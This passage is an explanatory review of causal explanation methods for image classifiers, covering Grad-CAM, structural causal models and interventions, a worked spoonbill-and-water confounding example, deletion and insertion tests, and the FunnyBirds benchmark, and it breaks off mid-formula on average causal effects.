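# Causal explanation of image classifiers when the visual factors are not variables of the network

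## Causes, correlations and interventions in image classification

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class, such as a bird species, from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose numerical settings are learned from labelled examples. Because nobody wrote the rules down, people who rely on a network often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. A causal explanation claims that changing a particular visual factor would change the network's output. Visual factors are properties of the depicted scene that a person can name, such as a beak, water or hair colour. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) defines explaining a prediction after the fact as finding which interpretable features make a causal difference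 to it.

### From pixels to a class, and back to a heat map

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, the pixel values $x$, and computes one score for each class. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, write this as

$$\hat{y} = f(x), \qquad P = \arg\max \hat{y},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the list of scores and the predicted class $P$ is the one with the highest score. During training, a loss function puts a number on each error, and the training procedure shifts every weight in the network in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. One can take the gradient of a class score with respect to the network's internal values in the same way, and many explanation methods start there.

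Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, contain layers that slide small filters across the grids they receive. Each of these convolutional layers produces one new grid, called an activation map, per filter. A large number in the map marks a place where that filter responded strongly. The maps from the last convolutional layer still show roughly where things are in the picture, and the layers after it turn those maps into class scores.

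An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a picture that gives each pixel or region a score for its importance to one output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method of making one from the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th activation map of that layer and $y^c$ the score for class $c$. The method first computes how fast $y^c$ changes with each cell of $A^k$, and averages those rates over all $Z$ cells:

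$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The result is a weight for the whole map. Grad-CAM then adds up the activation maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, this gives a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the photograph as a heat map. The final step keeps only the regions that count as evidence for class $c$.

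A derivative measures how the score would respond to a very small change in an activation, which is quite different from how it would respond if the beak were gone. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with a cruder but more direct measure, the change in the score when they masked a patch of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is weak, though higher than for earlier methods such as guided backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method, which scored 0.168.

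A heat map also marks regions of an image, and one region can contain several factors. AlRegib and Prabhushankar illustrate this with a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat bill. The map highlights the head and body, but the viewer has to recognise that these regions show a flat beak and a round, pink body, which flamingos also have. The network could be responding to the body's pinkness, its roundness, or both.

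Attribution maps can still help an investigator find a likely cause. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images per class from a search engine. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mislabelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same, a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps, the pattern of errors and the gain from rebalancing all point to gender cues as the cause of the errors. However, nobody tested this causal claim directly by changing only the hair in one doctor's photograph and comparing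 the network's outputs.

### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

The correlation between a disease and its symptom is symmetric, although only the disease acts on the symptom. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, states that nothing in the joint distribution of some variables determines how that distribution would change if someone changed the conditions. That information has to come from causal assumptions or experiments. *Causal Inference (2025)* reviews three formal languages for stating such assumptions (potential outcomes, causal graphs and structural models), and work on image classifiers mostly uses structural models.

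A **structural causal model** is a set of variables, each computed by a stated function from its direct causes and from independent noise:

$$X_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i, E_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of $X_i$, and $E_i$ for everything else that affects it. The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) borrow an example from Pearl. The season affects the chance of rain and whether the neighbours run their sprinkler, rain and the sprinkler each make the floor wet, and a wet floor is slippery.

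An **intervention**, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves every other function as it was:

$$P_M(y \mid do(x)) = P_{M_x}(y).$$

$M_x$ is the model $M$ with the function for $X$ replaced by the constant $x$. For example, turning the sprinkler off by hand removes the season's influence on the sprinkler without changing the season or the rain. Finding the sprinkler off, by contrast, is evidence about the season and therefore about rain.

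The **causal effect** of $X$ on $Y$ is the difference in the expected output between two interventions on $X$:

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] - E[Y \mid do(X = x')].$$

**Confounding** is an association between two variables produced by a common cause and not by one acting on the other:

$$X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y, \quad\text{so that in general}\quad E[Y \mid X = x] \neq E[Y \mid do(X = x)].$$

When there is confounding, observed averages are misleading about causal effects. Pearl stresses that no statistical test on the data alone can detect or remove confounding, because one must first judge what causes what.

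Effects are averages over a population. A **counterfactual** concerns one case, and it is the value $Y$ would have had in that case with $X$ changed and the background conditions $u$ held fixed:

$$Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u).$$

It is summer, it has not rained, the sprinkler was on and the floor was slippery. The causal counterfactual holds the weather fixed and changes only the sprinkler: had it been off, the floor would not have been slippery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a family of theories, popular since David Lewis's 1973 work, that explain causal claims through conditionals of the form "if the first event had not occurred, the second would not have occurred". In machine learning, "counterfactual" can also mean the nearest input that receives a different prediction. Parafita and Vitrià distinguish the search for such an input,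 which starts from a desired output and looks for some change that produces it, from a causal counterfactual, which starts from a change in a factor and accepts whatever output follows.

### A beak, some water and two networks

Suppose a photographer takes 1,000 pictures of birds, half in a wetland and half on dry ground. Every wetland picture shows water and no other picture does. The bird is a spoonbill in 90% of the wetland pictures and in 10% of the rest. We use "beak" to mean the flat, spoon-shaped bill, which is visible on every spoonbill and on no other bird. The place is a common cause of the water and, through the species, of the beak. Network A labels a picture "spoonbill" exactly when it shows a beak, and network B does so exactly when it shows water. We code the label "spoonbill" as 1 and any other label as 0.

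| Photograph shows | Number | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and beak | 450 | 1 | 1 |
| Water, no beak | 50 | 1 if a beak were added, now 0 | 1 |
| Beak, no water | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 450 | 0 | 0 |

Network A's average output is 0.9 on the pictures with water and 0.1 on the others, but this difference of 0.8 is entirely due to confounding. If we put water into all 1,000 pictures and leave the birds unchanged, half of the pictures still show a beak, so the average output is 0.5. If we remove the water from all of them, the average is again 0.5. The causal effect of water on network A is therefore $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. For network B, the same two interventions give averages of 1 and 0, so the effect of water is 1. The beak has no effect on network B, although B's average output also differs by 0.8 between pictures with and without a beak.

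Pearl's adjustment formula also gives the right answer in this example, without any change to the pictures. It compares pictures with and without water separately among those with a beak and those without, then averages the two differences, weighted by group size. Network A's output is constant within each group, so the adjusted effect of water is 0. The 100 exceptional pictures make this calculation possible. If every water picture showed a beak and no other picture did, networks A and B would agree on all 1,000 photographs, and only an intervention could distinguish them.

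Real networks can behave like network A. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network did not rely on colour. Flipping a bar's colour did not change the network's output, and the measured effect was 0. TCAV, an explanation method based on correlations, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

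The same mistake can occur in the formula for an attribution score. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the difference between the output for one input and the average output. It is computed by revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected output, and averaging over the possible orders. Suppose network A is given a picture with both water and a beak. If "revealing" water means observing it, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when water comes first and does not change when water comes second, so water receives $(0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2$. If it means setting water and letting the beak appear at its usual frequency, the output stays at 0.5 and water receives 0. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for setting rather than observing, using the simpler case of a function that returns its first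 input and ignores a second input that always equals the first. Under observation, the ignored input still receives part of the score. They traced the faulty observational reading to the theoretical justification of SHAP, a software package for computing such scores, whose calculations had used the interventional reading as an approximation.

A factor can have an average effect of 0 and still change the network's output for every picture. Suppose a third network outputs "spoonbill" when a picture shows a beak or water but not both, and half the pictures show a beak. The network then outputs "spoonbill" for half the pictures whether water is added to all of them or removed from all of them, yet changing the water in any picture flips the output. *Null importance (2026)* calls a feature causally null when setting it to any value leaves the whole distribution of the outcome unchanged, which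 is in general a stricter test than equal averages. Water meets even this definition, and only the counterfactual for an individual picture reveals its influence. Pearl makes the same point about medicine, where equal death rates with and without a treatment do not show how many patients the treatment killed and how many it saved.

### What causes the output and what makes the bird a spoonbill

Network B classifies 900 of the 1,000 birds correctly by relying on water, which is not a sound basis for identifying a species. Although water is only correlated with the species, it causes the network's output, with an effect of 1. A cue that the network uses is a cause of its output even if the cue is misleading, so an explanation of network B that left out water would be false.

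The confusion arises because "spoonbill" names two different variables. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations (2023)* distinguishes the prediction $\hat{Y}$, which is always an effect of the image, from the true label $Y$, which may be a cause of the image or share a common cause with it. A bird's species shapes its beak and so helps to produce the pixels. Painting water into the picture or a beak onto a duck does not change the species. So network A's cue does not make a bird a spoonbill either. The cue is a reliable sign of the species, but that is separate from its effect on the network. Janzing and colleagues make the same distinction by treating an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, whatever the causal relations among the corresponding features in the world.

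The Waterbirds dataset is close to a controlled version of the example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining cut-out birds with separate landscape photographs. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Mind the Tail* (2026) still reports 52.3% accuracy on the worst group after training on a random selection of the pictures.

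Such figures suggest that the background affects the output, but they do not measure how strongly. In *Mind the Tail*, two training selections had identical proportions of the four groups, but worst-group accuracy was 52.2% for the one that favoured difficult examples and 64.0% for the one that favoured easy ones. Worst-group accuracy therefore also depends on which birds the network was trained on. A direct measurement would place each test bird on both water and land and compare the outputs. This is possible with Waterbirds because, as *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds (2026)* notes, the dataset includes a pixel-level outline of every bird.

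Ordinary photographs come with no such outline, and an outline would not separate a beak's shape from its colour. The calculation for networks A and B was easy because "beak" and "water" were given as variables that we could set separately, but a real network receives pixels. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an effect assumes someone can change one factor without changing the others, and that this may be impossible, for example when two factors exclude each other. Sani and colleagues also accept that the prediction comes from the pixels and that a causal model over named features is a deliberately coarse approximation. Whether the network's own calculations already amount to a causal model is a separate question. Even if they do, we would still not know where in them, if anywhere, the beak is represented.

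## How causal ideas define explanations and test them

### Three questions about a decision already made

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of a network's decision has to be causal. AlRegib and Prabhushankar think it does not. They sort explanations by the question each one answers: "Why P?", "What if not P?" or "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is another class the network has learned. The map of the spoonbill's head and body answers "Why spoonbill?". An ornithologist who knows that flamingos look much the same there asks "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", and the map then marks the neck, because a spoonbill's neck lacks the flamingo's S-shape. If the alternative is a fox, the map covers the whole bird. Their example of "What if not P?" is a photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat. When the calculation suppresses the dog's features, the map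 moves to the cat, which would have decided the output without the dog.

Grad-CAM can answer all three questions without altering the photograph. Its ordinary form answers "Why P?", reversing the sign of the gradient answers "What if not P?", and using the gradient of a loss that compares the prediction P with Q answers "Why P, rather than Q?"

Their Definition II.1 covers all three cases. Let $\mathcal{T}_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}_M$ be the features that the network has learned and $Y$ any class. An explanation is any function $\mathcal{M}(\cdot)$ that maximises

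$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{T}_i \,\Big|\, Y\Big),$$

the probability of a set of features given the class. The probability runs backwards from the decision to the features, whereas a causal effect runs forwards from an intervention to the output.

Network A from the bird example responds only to the beak. It labels 500 pictures "spoonbill", and all 500 show a beak, so the probability of a beak given the label is 1. Water appears in 450 of them, so its probability is 0.9, although its causal effect on network A is 0. Every bird in the collection has feathers, so feathers tie with the beak at 1. The definition does restrict the set to "required" features that "specifically lead to" the class, but those words add a causal condition that the probability cannot express. AlRegib and Prabhushankar also argue that the three answers together are complete. Their proof splits each class's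 probability according to whether certain features are in use, but such a split adds up to the whole for any features, including water.

They acknowledge this limit and call the explanations "observed" because the method reads off features after the network has decided. They also allow the features to overlap, which rules out changing one while the rest stay the same. They stop there for practical reasons. An image allows many possible interventions, and after any one of them it is hard to tell whether the output changed because of the intended manipulation or something else it disturbed. They see no way to intervene on some data, such as seismic sections, which are pictures of rock layers. In the lecture slides *Causality and Visual Explainability*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) call causality "the forbidden word" of the field and conclude that existing explanations do not highlight causal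 features.

### Explanation as a simplified causal model

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, argue instead that explanations must be causal models. They argue that someone who asks for an explanation is asking which changes to the input would change the output and which would not. If someone explains that a network reported a pedestrian because it detected a head, the listener will infer that removing the head would have made the network less likely to report a pedestrian. If that is false, the explanation has misled the listener, however often heads and pedestrians occur together. There is also a practical reason to require causal models, since firms that use networks for credit scoring have to justify the decisions to regulators.

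Harradon and colleagues object to gradient methods in particular because a gradient describes only a small neighbourhood of the input. Within that neighbourhood, tiny computed changes that no person would notice can alter a network's answer, so its behaviour there may have little to do with anything a person could name. They add a condition on the variables as well. A statement that one particular neuron caused the detection may be correct, but it does not let anyone ask what a head contributed. The model should therefore use human concepts, preserve the joint distribution of the network's inputs and outputs, and respond to interventions on the input as the network does. (They go on to fit a model to variables extracted from the network's activations.)

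Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) state the idea more generally in *What is Missing?*. They treat the network as a structural causal model $\mathfrak{C}$ that is too complex for a person to follow, and an explanation as a simpler causal model $\mathfrak{C}'$ that preserves the causal relationships relevant to the user's question. How much to simplify depends on the user and the task. On this view, even a basic gradient map is a crude causal model, because it replaces the network with a linear function and treats each pixel's slope as its influence.

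AlRegib and Prabhushankar would call the same kind of map a correlation. Both descriptions can be right because they concern different variables. The map describes the causal effect of tiny changes in pixels or activations, but not the effect of the beak. A reader who concludes from a region's high score that the beak mattered is making an untested causal claim. The 2026 definition is broad enough to count almost any calculation on a network as some simplified model. It becomes restrictive only when someone states which interventions the simplified model must predict correctly.

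A network may raise the score for one class because features of a rival class are missing, much as the spoonbill's neck lacks the S-shape, but an attribution map can mark only what is in the picture. Hesse and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions. They inserted a colourful patch into every benign training image and into no malignant one. The trained network was right on 99% of new images that followed this rule and 2% of those that reversed it. The researchers then trained a network with a penalty on attribution to the patch, computed for the correct class. The penalty cut the share of attribution inside the patch from 0.40 to 0.08, but the network still used the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Its accuracy on malignant lesions was 88% without patches and 17% when they added patches. When they also penalised attribution for the wrong class, the accuracy with patches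 rose to 43%.

Non-causal explanations are still useful, mainly as a source of hypotheses. AlRegib and Prabhushankar used a map to explain why a traffic-sign network did not classify a no-turn sign as a stop sign. The map marked the bottom left corner, whereas a person would point to the missing letters. Since the stop sign was the only one of 14 signs with its many-sided outline, they inferred that the network's decision depended on whether that corner had a slanted edge. Someone could test this hypothesis by redrawing the corner. They also report that using contrastive features in classification improved accuracy by 4% on noisy images and by 5.2% on images from an unfamiliar source. The features can improve prediction in this way without identifying which factor caused the original decision.

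### Deleting and inserting pixels

Researchers who define explanations without causal language often still test them by intervening. Prabhushankar and AlRegib acknowledge this in their slides, where they compare two methods by masking images according to each method's map and checking which method's masked images keep the higher class score.

The best-known tests of this sort come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Before that, many researchers had judged a map by how well it matched a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network might recognise a car by the road. A map that marked the road would then be correct, and the comparison with the box would count against it. They proposed two "causal metrics" that need no human annotation. The deletion test works as follows:

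1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the attribution map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant grey and record the probability that the network now gives to its original class.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is grey.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

Each step is an intervention on pixels. If $S(t)$ is the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the pixels and $b$ the fill-in value, the score is

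$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P\big(c \mid do(x_{S(t)} = b)\big)\, dt,$$

with all other pixels left as they were. A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell early. The insertion test begins with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in ranked order, and there a large area is good.

Suppose that a beak fills 5% of a picture and water 40%, and that each disappears in a single step. Network A's output falls to 0 as soon as the beak is removed. A map that ranks the beak first therefore gets a deletion score of 0.05, and one that ranks the water first gets 0.45. The corresponding insertion scores are 0.95 and 0.55, so the correct map does better on both tests. The tests can also disagree. If a network answers "spoonbill" to a beak *or* water, its output falls only after both are removed, and the deletion score is 0.45 in either order. The insertion score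 is still better with the beak first, at 0.95 against 0.60, but only because the beak is smaller. The deletion score depends on how early a map ranks all the regions that can sustain the answer, while the insertion score depends on how early it ranks enough of the picture to produce it.

Neither test measures whether the network relies on the right evidence. AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe a scan from a COVID patient on which Grad-CAM and a related method both missed the diseased region. The related method still scored better on deletion and insertion, because the network was more confident when given only the region that method had marked. The case is better described as a failure of the network, although they present it as a failure of the metrics. The network reached the right diagnosis from the wrong part of the scan, much as network B recognises spoonbills by the water.

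### Whether the mask causes the drop

A more serious objection is that a photograph with a grey hole is off-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data. If the class probability falls, the cause may be the lost beak or the strange hole. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) credits this argument to Hooker and colleagues. Petsiuk and colleagues had already noticed a version of this problem, in which revealing an oval region on a plain canvas could make a network predict "balloon". They used blur for insertion to avoid such sharp edges, but kept grey for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

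The choice of fill-in can change how attribution methods rank under deletion. Picard and colleagues found this when they compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, using ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

They also proved that the problem arises even in a transparent linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $-w_i x_i$. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the pixel's value. For two pixels with values 0.1 and 1 and weights 5 and 1, zeroing lowers the output by 0.5 and 1, so the second pixel matters more, but adding noise raises it by an average of 2.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value are therefore best under the first fill-in, and methods that show the gradient alone are best under the second. In causal terms, each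 fill-in measures a different effect because it compares the original pixel with a different second setting, so a pixel's importance has no single value unless that setting is specified.

Insertion gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from the training distribution, so maps score well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. For deletion, 80% of the score accumulates on images that are still fairly ordinary. Every existing fill-in they tried either left information behind or pushed the image away from the training distribution, and painting in plausible content with a generative model did not solve the problem. With most fill-ins, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image made entirely of the fill-in. They propose computing, for each network,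 a fill-in image that produces zeros in the network's last internal layer, and they report a better compromise between the two faults.

Another reply is to remove the same pixels from the training images and train a new network on them. The training images then include the masks, but the result describes the new network rather than the original. Network B, for example, relies entirely on water. If someone greys out the water in every picture and trains a new network, that network can reach full accuracy by using the beak, which would wrongly suggest that water was unimportant to B. The new network could also learn that a large grey area means a wetland, since the outline of a mask can reveal what was behind it.

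*In-domain* deletion avoids switching networks. The network under study learns from incomplete images from the start, so the deletions in the test resemble those it saw in training. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses an in-domain score based on single deletions to rank 23 attribution methods. Networks designed to be explainable beat standard ones by a large margin. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, could outperform both Grad-CAM-style maps and methods based on masking. The benchmark also found a trade-off between a network's accuracy and the quality of its maps. In-domain deletion applies only to networks whose training included such deletions, and most networks in use were not trained that way.

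An easier precaution is to include a control. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse and colleagues pasted patches into the corners of photographs to test whether particular content suppressed units in a network. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with a patch chosen for its suppressing content. The random patches created similar edges, so the unnatural look of the image can explain only a small part of the fall. In a further test, eight chosen patches changed the predicted class in 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of that difference came from new evidence the patches added. When they blocked every increase in activation, so that the patches could only suppress, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%.

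Recent papers still differ on how far to trust deletion tests. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses deletion and insertion, with heavy blur as the fill-in because it keeps images closer to real ones. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) fills with the average colour and adds ROAD, a second test that estimates the missing pixels by noisy interpolation. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method to do well on deletion and insertion, so good scores on those tests are then weak evidence that its maps are right. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), by contrast, calls deletion "itself suspect" and considers rankings of rival methods untrustworthy. It limits its negative result to the detection of generated images, noting that several methods beat a random baseline on photographs of objects. On this evidence, deletion can support the claim that a map is better than chance,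 preferably with more than one fill-in, but not a fine ranking of methods based on a single fill-in.

### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided holes in photographs by rendering invented birds from three-dimensional models. Their dataset contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 species. Each bird has a neutral body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 types of feet, 6 pairs of wings and 9 tails. Each species is one of the 2,592 possible combinations. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary at random. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

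To remove a beak, the software renders the same scene again without it. Whatever was behind the beak appears in its place, and the light, the viewpoint and the other parts stay the same. Half of the training images had between zero and five parts removed at random, so the network was also trained on birds without beaks. For an incomplete bird, the training target assigns equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. A complete bird always has five parts, so removing one never turns it into another species.

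The importance of part $p$ in image $x$ is the fall in the network's score for the correct class when only that part goes:

$$\Delta_p(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } p}).$$

To compare an attribution map with these values, Hesse and colleagues add up the map's scores within each part. They then run six checks, grouped under three headings.

*Completeness* combines four of them. The parts the explanation marks as important should include a set sufficient to identify the species. Keeping only those parts should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. The explanation should also leave out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5%. *Correctness* tests whether the explanation ranks the five parts in the same order as $\Delta_p$. *Contrastivity* uses two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the pictured bird. An explanation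 for one of those species should give more weight to that species' pair, which is close to a measurable form of "Why P, rather than Q?".

The study covered 24 combinations of network and method, and the table shows a selection on a scale from 0 to 1. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, scores pixels by averaging the network's output over many randomly masked copies of the image.

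| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | built in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
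| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet came first. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, so a map of separate regions suits it. Chefer LRP, a method designed for transformers, shared second place with Grad-CAM on VGG16. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since retraining a network changed the mean score by up to 0.039 in the cases the team checked. LIME's means were only about 0.3 because it marks regions as important or unimportant without giving graded scores, and the average counted the missing results as zeros. Its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91.

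The scores in the correctness column are worse than they look, because 0.5 means no correlation. Each score is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the explanation and the measured importance. The best result, 0.79, corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to 0.10, and ProtoPNet's 0.24 to −0.52. Most methods were much better at finding the parts that mattered than at estimating how much each one mattered. Hesse and colleagues add that the format may be partly at fault, since one number per region may be too simple a description of what the network computes.

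ProtoPNet explains a decision by pairing a patch of the image with a similar patch from the training data. Of 1,000 such patches, only 510 touched the same bird part as their partner, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird at all. The team also examined a method that finds regions to swap between two images so that the prediction changes. When two birds differed by about four parts, the method proposed nearly three swaps on average between non-matching regions, such as an eye and a neck. The renderer labels every part, so these mismatches can be identified without someone judging them by eye, as photographs would require.

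The measured importance is a simplification, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, because removing one part at a time treats each part's contribution as separate. Only 50 of the 2,592 combinations are species, so a few parts may be enough to identify a bird. The network's score may then barely fall when any single part is removed, even though it would fall sharply without several. The completeness checks partly compensate by removing parts together.

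The results on rendered birds may also not carry over to photographs. The team tried more realistic textures and backgrounds and found their analysis largely unaffected, because the networks learned to ignore them. But the benchmark's backgrounds contain no information about the species, whereas in photographs water and waterbirds tend to appear together. An explanation method that mistakes a correlated background for a cause would therefore lose little on its benchmark score. Removing a beak also removes both its shape and its colour, so the test cannot show which of the two the network used. The results also varied between networks within the benchmark. Grad-CAM's mean fell from 0.86 on VGG16 to 0.66 on the transformer, which gives little reason to expect the same ranking for a different network trained on real birds.

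Known factors also let researchers compare a crude intervention with a proper one. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse and colleagues added the colourful patch to malignant lesion images in two ways, once as the makers of the biased dataset would have done and once by pasting in a square cut from another image. The average score for "malignant" fell by 0.67 with the proper insertion and by 0.92 with the pasted square, so the cruder method overstated the effect by more than a third. In a simpler test with coloured dots, the two methods agreed. This comparison isn't possible for an ordinary photograph of a spoonbill, because removing the beak means filling the gap with something else, which may have an effect of its own.

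## In what sense a neural network is a structural causal model

### The claim and its premises

Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute such difficulties partly to the network itself. In their lecture slides they conclude that the causal role of visual factors is hard to assess in deep learning because "disjoint features are not available" and "the neural network is not a structured causal model". ("Structured" has the same meaning here as "structural".) Disjoint factors are factors that someone can change one at a time while all the others keep their values. The argument has four steps:

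1. To test whether a factor causes the output, an investigator fixes that factor and varies the others.
2. This requires a separate variable for each factor.
3. The network contains only pixels and units, which are the individual numbers it calculates between the pixels and the output. No fixed set of pixels is the beak in every photograph.
4. The investigator therefore cannot run the test directly.

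They add that, because networks are not structural causal models, "there is no simple mechanism to intervene". Readers can check this claim against the definition of a structural causal model.

### The computational graph as a causal model

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, the paper that the slides cite, requires variables, a function for each variable inside the model, and a probability distribution over the background variables that come from outside. An image classifier has all of these. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network as a chain of functions:

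$$X \;\xrightarrow{\;f_1\;}\; L_1 \;\xrightarrow{\;f_2\;}\; L_2 \;\xrightarrow{\;f_3\;}\; Y.$$

The image $X$ is the only background variable, and its distribution is set by the collection of photographs the investigator wants to study. $L_1$ and $L_2$ are layers of units, $Y$ is the output, and the functions are the calculations the network learned in training. These calculations are deterministic, so the noise terms in the general definition are zero. The causal graph is the computational graph, the chain of calculations from pixels through units to output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this view as standard in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal calculations.

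Intervening is also simple. An investigator can set a unit to zero, replace the function of a group of units, or copy in the value that a unit took for another image. The software then recalculates everything downstream and leaves the other functions unchanged, as $do(\cdot)$ requires.

Observing a unit inside the network also differs from intervening on it. A unit can rise and fall with the output, as water did in network A, merely because both depend on the same pixels. In that case, changing the unit's value directly does not change the output.

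Much of what makes causal inference hard in medicine is absent in a neural network. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated, and rarely knows the functions that link treatment to recovery. An investigator knows the network's functions and can run the same photograph twice with one unit changed. As Goyal and colleagues note, an image's pixels fully determine the output, so confounding does not arise at that level.

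The premise that a network is not a structural causal model is therefore false if read literally, but correcting it gains little by itself. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's architecture. The useful information is in the size of the effects.

### The average effect of one input

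Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, used the causal model to measure how strongly one input affects one output. They first substitute the functions of the hidden units into one another, which leaves a single function $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_k)$ from inputs to output. The average causal effect of setting input $x_i$ to the value $\alpha$ is then

$$\mathrm{ACE}(x_i = \alpha) = E[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}_i.$$

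The baseline is the average of the first term over all values in the input's range, with each value equally likely.

The obvious way to compute the first term is to set the input to $\alpha$ in every training example, run the network on each and average the outputs. This is correct only if the inputs do not cause one another, because otherwise changing one should also change others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours because they depict the same object, but painting over one patch does not change the next. The inputs can therefore share causes, and setting one still leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged.

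Running every example for every value is slow, so they use an approximation:

$$E[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\mu)\,\Sigma\big).$$

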